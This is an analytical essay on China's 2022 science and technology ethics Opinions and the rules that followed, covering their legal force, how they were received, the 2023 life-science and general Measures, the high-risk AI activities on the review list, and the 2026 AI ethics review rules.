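Article 3 of the older Administrative Penalty Law, reproduced in CECC's *Administrative Penalty Law of the People's Republic of China*, requires penalties to be provided for in laws, regulations or rules, and makes a penalty without a legal basis void. The 2021 revision, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), likewise defines a penalty as punishment "in accordance with law". Unlike the 2016 Measures, joint opinions are not a law, a regulation or a rule, so they cannot create penalties. The State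 Council's general office (2018) also forbids agencies to create penalties in their own normative documents, though its notice does not mention joint Party and state documents.

So a province that wanted to fine a company for skipping ethics review would need another law or rule that authorizes the fine. The wording of the Opinions is consistent with this, since they call the sanctions "handling" (处理) rather than penalties and require officials to apply them in accordance with laws and rules. Several of the sanctions do not require a power to fine, because a funder can make repayment a condition of a grant and an employer can discipline its staff. These sanctions are far easier to apply to a university researcher than to a company funded by private investment.

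Fan finds that judges may use joint documents in their reasoning, but only to supplement administrative norms. A judge could therefore cite the Opinions when interpreting a ministry's ethics rule, but could not uphold a fine based on the Opinions alone. According to Peng Zhongli's *The Concept of State Policy in the Chinese Legal Context* (2023), courts interpret "state policy" broadly and may cite most normative documents from state bodies as state policy. Peng wants only administrative bodies to have the power to make state policy, which would leave it unclear whether a text co-issued by a Party office counts. Hu Changyun's *The Connection Between Party Rules and National Laws* (2024) describes joint documents as partly Party rules and partly state law, and notes that their legality has long been disputed.

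In practice, officials may treat normative documents as binding even when they are not formally law. *On Courts' Incidental Review of Normative Documents* (He Haibo, 2021) describes such documents as far outnumbering formal legislation. It focuses on documents from government agencies, and argues that weak supervision makes them work almost like law, to the point that some enforcement officers know the documents but not the statutes. A company whose regulator treats the Opinions this way has good reason to set up an ethics committee, even if nobody can fine it for not having one.

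### Reception

The science ministry presented the Opinions as overdue, and vice-minister Xiangli Bin said that the existing system could not keep up with the growth of Chinese science. In Li (2022), *Embedding Ethics into Sci-Tech R&D*, he calls the text China's first comprehensive guideline on the subject and says that it filled the gaps. It is fair to call it the first comprehensive guideline, since earlier rules went field by field, but premature to say that it filled the gaps, because it leaves others to write the high-risk list, the standards for committees and the details of re-review. Xiangli also said, in Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022), that experts in science, ethics and law had drawn up the principles after consulting many scientists, and that the principles fully absorbed the international consensus. His minister, Wang Zhigang, instead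 stressed that the Opinions would support China's self-reliance in science and technology.

Much of the early praise came from people close to the system. Zhai Xiaomei, who welcomed the attention to life and dignity, sat on the National Ethics Committee. *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022), from Zeng's centre, said that ethics should become as basic to modern science as scientific principles are. In the China Daily article, Zeng said that AI badly needed a full review system and was weak on personal data and on users' right to know and choose. The Opinions protect privacy and choice in principle, but they don't specify whether an app's users count as research participants when the company experiments on them.

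*“Ethics first” reform for medical research in China* (2024), a post on the BMJ's blog site, criticizes some of China's ethics policies for being unclear about how to implement them. The Opinions are open to the same criticism because they don't define "sensitive areas" or "high-risk" activities. But vagueness is normal in a document that tells ministries to write rules, so the criticism applies more strongly to the ministries' rules than to the Opinions. Joy Zhang is more concerned about China's capacity to govern research than about the wording of its rules. In *Governing at speed?* (2026), written after two children's deaths in gene-therapy trials came to light, she asks whether China can learn to govern research as fast as its science grows, the same problem Xiangli had described four years earlier.

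Zhang's most specific objection, made in a BioNews commentary on the National Ethics Committee's later genome-editing guidelines, is that public engagement in the 2022 Opinions amounts to transparency and data sharing and gives people no say in which research should go ahead. The text supports her main point, though it does not mention data sharing. It requires a mechanism for disclosure but only encourages participation, whereas the 2021 draft required mechanisms for both. The final version also dropped the draft's references to a public register and to "supervision by society". Under the Opinions, where people disagree about a technology, institutions and scientists are to popularise the science and guide the public to see the matter scientifically. The Opinions encourage scientists to discuss ethics with the public but do not require anyone to take the public's views into account.

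## How did the Opinions become the 2023 Measures?

The Opinions left the detailed rules to ministries, provinces and institutions. Jiangxi province issued a plan in July 2022, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences adopted its own ethics rules in October. The Opinions also led to a task force on ethics teaching in universities, according to Joy Zhang and Lei's essay for the Hastings Center. Most universities and companies had no national rules on how to run a review until 2023, when the life-science Measures came out in February and the 2023 Measures in September.

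### Why there were two sets

The life-science Measures began as a revision of the 2016 Measures. Zhang and Lei report that the health ministry started the revision within a couple of months of He Jiankui's announcement and published a draft in March 2021, a year before the Opinions appeared. Lei advised on the drafting, so this account is close to first-hand. The final text is consistent with it, since Article 1 lists four laws and one regulation as the basis, including the Civil Code and the Biosecurity Law, and does not mention the Opinions.

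The science ministry wrote the 2023 Measures to carry out the Opinions. It published its draft in April 2023, two months after the health ministry had finished the life-science Measures. The most likely reason for having two texts is that the ministries were running separate projects on different timetables. The National Ethics Committee and the State Council approved the life-science Measures, and the Central Science and Technology Commission approved the 2023 Measures.

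Two articles connect the life-science Measures with the 2023 Measures. Article 53 of the life-science Measures requires medical research on the national high-risk list to also follow the rules for that list, although no list existed yet. Under Article 54 of the 2023 Measures, a ministry's special rules for its own field take priority if they conform to the spirit of the Measures. So a hospital looks first to the life-science Measures, then to the 2023 Measures for expert re-review and anything else the life-science Measures leave out.

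### What the life-science Measures changed

The life-science Measures extend ethics review to universities and research institutes. These institutions must have a committee if they do research on people, as must larger hospitals and public health bodies (Article 5). An institution without a capable committee can ask another institution's committee, or a regional one, to do the review. A psychology department now needs approval to test students in its own laboratory, which the 2016 Measures did not cover.

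The life-science Measures omit the 2016 fine of up to 30,000 yuan. The health ministry issued them under a notice, not as a ministerial order, so they could not create a fine. They require health authorities to punish hospitals "according to law" and leave universities and institutes to the departments that oversee them. Authorities must publish the action they take, and serious offenders go into the national database of research misconduct (Article 48).

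Zhang and Lei welcomed most of this but made three criticisms. The first was that the Measures do not directly address privately funded research. Article 28 covers a company only when it works with a hospital or university, or receives samples or data from one. The hospital or university must then review the study, limit the use of the samples or data by contract and supervise their disposal. A company that recruits its own volunteers is not covered. The 2023 Measures closed most of this gap seven months later, at least on paper, by making companies responsible for review.

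Zhang and Lei also feared that the exemptions in Article 32 would become a loophole as research moved out of hospitals and universities. Researchers can skip review if they use public data, anonymised data, existing samples within the scope of the original consent, or cell lines from biobanks, as long as the study doesn't harm anyone or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The condition on commercial interests rules out a good deal of company research. But the article doesn't specify who decides whether a study qualifies, so in practice the researcher may decide alone.

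Their third criticism was that nobody has to examine the records researchers file in a national database. Their example, He Jiankui, is a poor one because the clinical trial register did question his application, but the criticism is sound. Article 24 requires researchers, committees and institutions to upload accurate information before a study begins, and inspectors are supposed to check later whether they did so honestly and on time, but no one has to examine the entry first.

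It is also unclear whether committees can do the work. Wu and Kong (2023), in *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China*, cite a hospital where 54.1% of 678 consent forms broke the rules. They complain that the life-science Measures require at least seven members but don't specify the balance of professions, so the quality of review varies between committees.

### Are the 2016 Measures still in force?

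The life-science Measures contain no clause repealing the 2016 Measures. In October 2023, Wu and Kong wrote that both were in effect and that this was causing confusion. For example, if a hospital team studies anonymised patient records, the 2016 Measures require review because they cover research on medical records, but the life-science Measures may exempt the study.

The health ministry does not seem to have published a repeal since then, so the 2016 Measures may still be formally in force. The notice that issued the life-science Measures could hardly have repealed a ministerial order by itself. A table in Enkai Zhang's 2026 article lists the 2016 Measures without marking them as repealed, but this is weak evidence because the table also doesn't mark a 2009 rule that the article describes as repealed.

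Local officials appear to have stopped relying on the 2016 Measures. Shenzhen replaced its local review standard in 2024 to match the new title, and in its explanation it called the 2016 text the "original" Measures. Chongqing's review guidance of December 2024 lists the life-science Measures among its bases but not the 2016 ones. The 2016 Measures could still matter because they set a fine for hospitals without an ethics committee, and the new text has no equivalent.

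### The Opinions and the 2023 Measures compared

| Subject | Opinions | 2023 Measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Party and state policy | Art. 1: Science and Technology Progress Law and the Opinions | New basis in statute |
| Work needing a committee's review | Work on humans or laboratory animals | Art. 2: also other work that may put health, the environment, public order or sustainable development at risk | New category |
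| Principles | Five | Art. 3: the same five | Copied |
| Mandatory committees | For sensitive work in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI | Art. 4: the same rule; Art. 7: at least seven members | Copied, with details added |
| Registration | High-risk projects | Arts. 43–45: committees and listed projects, within 30 days; yearly reports | Made precise |
| High-risk list | National Ethics Committee draws it up | Art. 25 and appendix: seven activities; science ministry publishes the list | Made precise; committee's role weakened |
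| Expert re-review | Provinces and ministries set it up | Arts. 26–33: at least five experts, two thirds of whom must agree | Made precise |
| Exemption from re-review | None | Art. 34: if state regulation already covers ethics | Weakened |
| Emergency review | Fast procedure | Arts. 35–39: usually within 72 hours | Made precise |
| Sanctions | Stopping work, repayment, loss of qualifications, funding bans | Arts. 47–51: violations listed, penalties left to other rules | Violations made precise, sanctions weakened |

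The new category in Article 2 matters most for artificial intelligence. Under the Opinions, a team that trained a model without recruiting volunteers did not necessarily need a committee's approval. It now does if a risk assessment finds one of the listed kinds of risk. Article 15 also gives committees criteria for judging software, which the hospital rules lacked. Algorithms must be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and developers must have adequate measures to protect users.

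Many of the details come from medical rules. The minimum of seven members and the annual report due by 31 March were already in the 2016 Measures, and the 72-hour limit for emergencies was in the life-science Measures. The voting rule is different, because a decision needs two thirds of the members present and a meeting needs only five members. In a committee of fifteen, four people could therefore approve a project if those present included each required type of member, whereas the life-science Measures would require eight votes.

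The science ministry defined violations in more detail than punishments, which it left to other laws and rules. The first violation in Article 47 is obtaining approval by fraud or forging the approval documents, which is what He Jiankui's team did. The article also covers starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and interfering with a review. Article 49 fixes a weakness of the Opinions by having the province's science department organise the investigation if an institution has no department above it, as with most private companies.

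The National Ethics Committee lost its guiding role. Under Article 40, the science ministry provides overall guidance and should listen to the committee's professional and academic advice on important matters.

### The AI activities on the list

Four of the seven activities that need expert re-review are biological or medical. They are making new species with major effects on people or nature, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, basic research that changes the genes of human embryos or reproductive cells, and clinical studies of invasive brain implants. The other three concern artificial intelligence, as the industry ministry's explanation of its 2026 AI rules confirms:

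- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, apps and other systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The Opinions name artificial intelligence as a field but list none of these three activities. What counted as high-risk AI was therefore decided after March 2022, and that decision affects a software company far more than the mention of the field did.

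The other two AI items mainly concern harm to people's minds or bodies, while the item on public opinion covers influence over society, whether or not that influence is harmful. It also sets no threshold, such as a number of users.

### One algorithm under three sets of rules

Articles 2 and 3 of the 2016 Measures covered only biomedical research in medical institutions, so the Measures did not apply to, for example, a company building an algorithm that chooses which news tens of millions of people see.

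From March 2022, the Opinions required the company to assess or review the algorithm's ethical risks. The company needed a committee only if its work was "sensitive", and expert re-review depended on a list that did not exist yet, so a short internal assessment would probably have been enough.

Since 1 December 2023, the company has had to put the project through ethics review if the assessment finds a risk to public order. Its own ethics committee does the review, or another institution's if it has none. The project leader submits the plan, an account of the likely risks and emergency measures, the sources of money and data, and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

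The committee also judges whether the algorithm is on the list (Article 5). If it is, the committee's approval is only preliminary, and the company must apply to the province or to the ministry in charge of its industry. That authority forms a panel of at least five outside experts to check whether the first review was lawful and reasonable. The experts must consider the needs of technological development and China's actual conditions, which gives them some room to be lenient. If two thirds of the panel agree, the committee can give final approval. The company then has 30 days to register the project, and the committee must normally check on it at least every six months.

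The weak point is that a committee appointed by the company judges whether the list covers a project, and so whether outside experts will see it. A company that thinks of its news feed as entertainment could conclude in good faith that the list doesn't apply.

Even a listed algorithm may be exempt from re-review. Article 34 allows this if the state already controls the activity through approval or similar measures and makes ethics part of that control. Article 26 of the AI ethics rules issued in 2026 extends the exemption to registration and filing schemes for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, again only if these schemes cover ethics. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. News feeds are one of the clearest cases for expert re-review, but they are among the most likely to be exempt because they use recommendation algorithms.

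### What followed, up to 2026

The Opinions called for ethical norms in particular fields, and the National Ethics Committee has written several. In February 2024 the science ministry released guidelines from two of the committee's subcommittees for researchers' reference, one on brain-computer interfaces and one on mixing human and animal cells. According to CSET's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), a translation of the first, the guidelines urge moderation, especially with devices meant to enhance healthy people. Guidelines on human genome editing followed in July. All three deal with activities on the high-risk list, so they give ethics committees and expert panels more specific guidance than the five principles do.

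In BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines*, Joy Zhang reads the genome-editing text as a turn towards supporting such research. The text treats editing ordinary body cells separately from making changes that children would inherit. Zhai Xiaomei, one of its main authors, said it was meant to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on inherited changes. Zhang notes that the guidelines require special ethics training for researchers but don't explain who should provide it. She also suggests that the government considered the committee's mission complete when it took away the committee's administrative role in 2023. The later guidelines make this doubtful, since the committee still has much to write.

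Two more guidelines followed in 2025. *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes stricter limits for brain organoids, small brain-like tissues grown from human cells, and for embryo models made from stem cells. In August 2025, Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported a guideline on medical research in neurotechnology. Both articles name the science ministry as the issuer, though the committee probably drafted the guidelines, as it had in 2024. A guideline on human genetic data came out on 25 May 2026, according to China Daily's *人体基因数据研究伦理指引 ethical guidelines for human genetic data research* (2026).

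Medicine also got an administrative regulation, which outranks both sets of Measures. The State Council adopted Order No. 818 on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers clinical research on new techniques that act on human cells or molecules, and their later use in treatment, and it forbids work that violates ethical principles. The timing fits the Opinions' promise of research on legislation in the life sciences and medicine by 2025, but the Opinions explain the regulation only in part, because the health ministry had published a first draft in 2019.

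The industry ministry published draft rules for artificial intelligence in August 2025, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and replaces "management" with "review" in its title. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported in early April that ten departments had issued it. Article 1 cites both the Opinions and the 2023 Measures. Article 2 limits the rules mainly to research and development that may raise ethical risks, although SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) describes them as a framework for all AI activities.

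The 2026 AI rules add privacy and controllability to the five principles of the Opinions. Committees must ask how developers chose their training data, whether users can intervene in the system and whether logs can be used to trace what happened. The same three AI activities need expert re-review as in 2023, and the ministry's explanation repeats them word for word. For penalties, the rules refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

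These rules also add detail to some of the vaguer promises in the Opinions, such as regional review centres. Article 11 lets provinces and ministries set up centres that review AI projects for other institutions, which should help small companies that can't staff a committee. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project. Institutions working together may accept each other's reviews (Article 18). In May 2026 the industry ministry began trying out the system in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).
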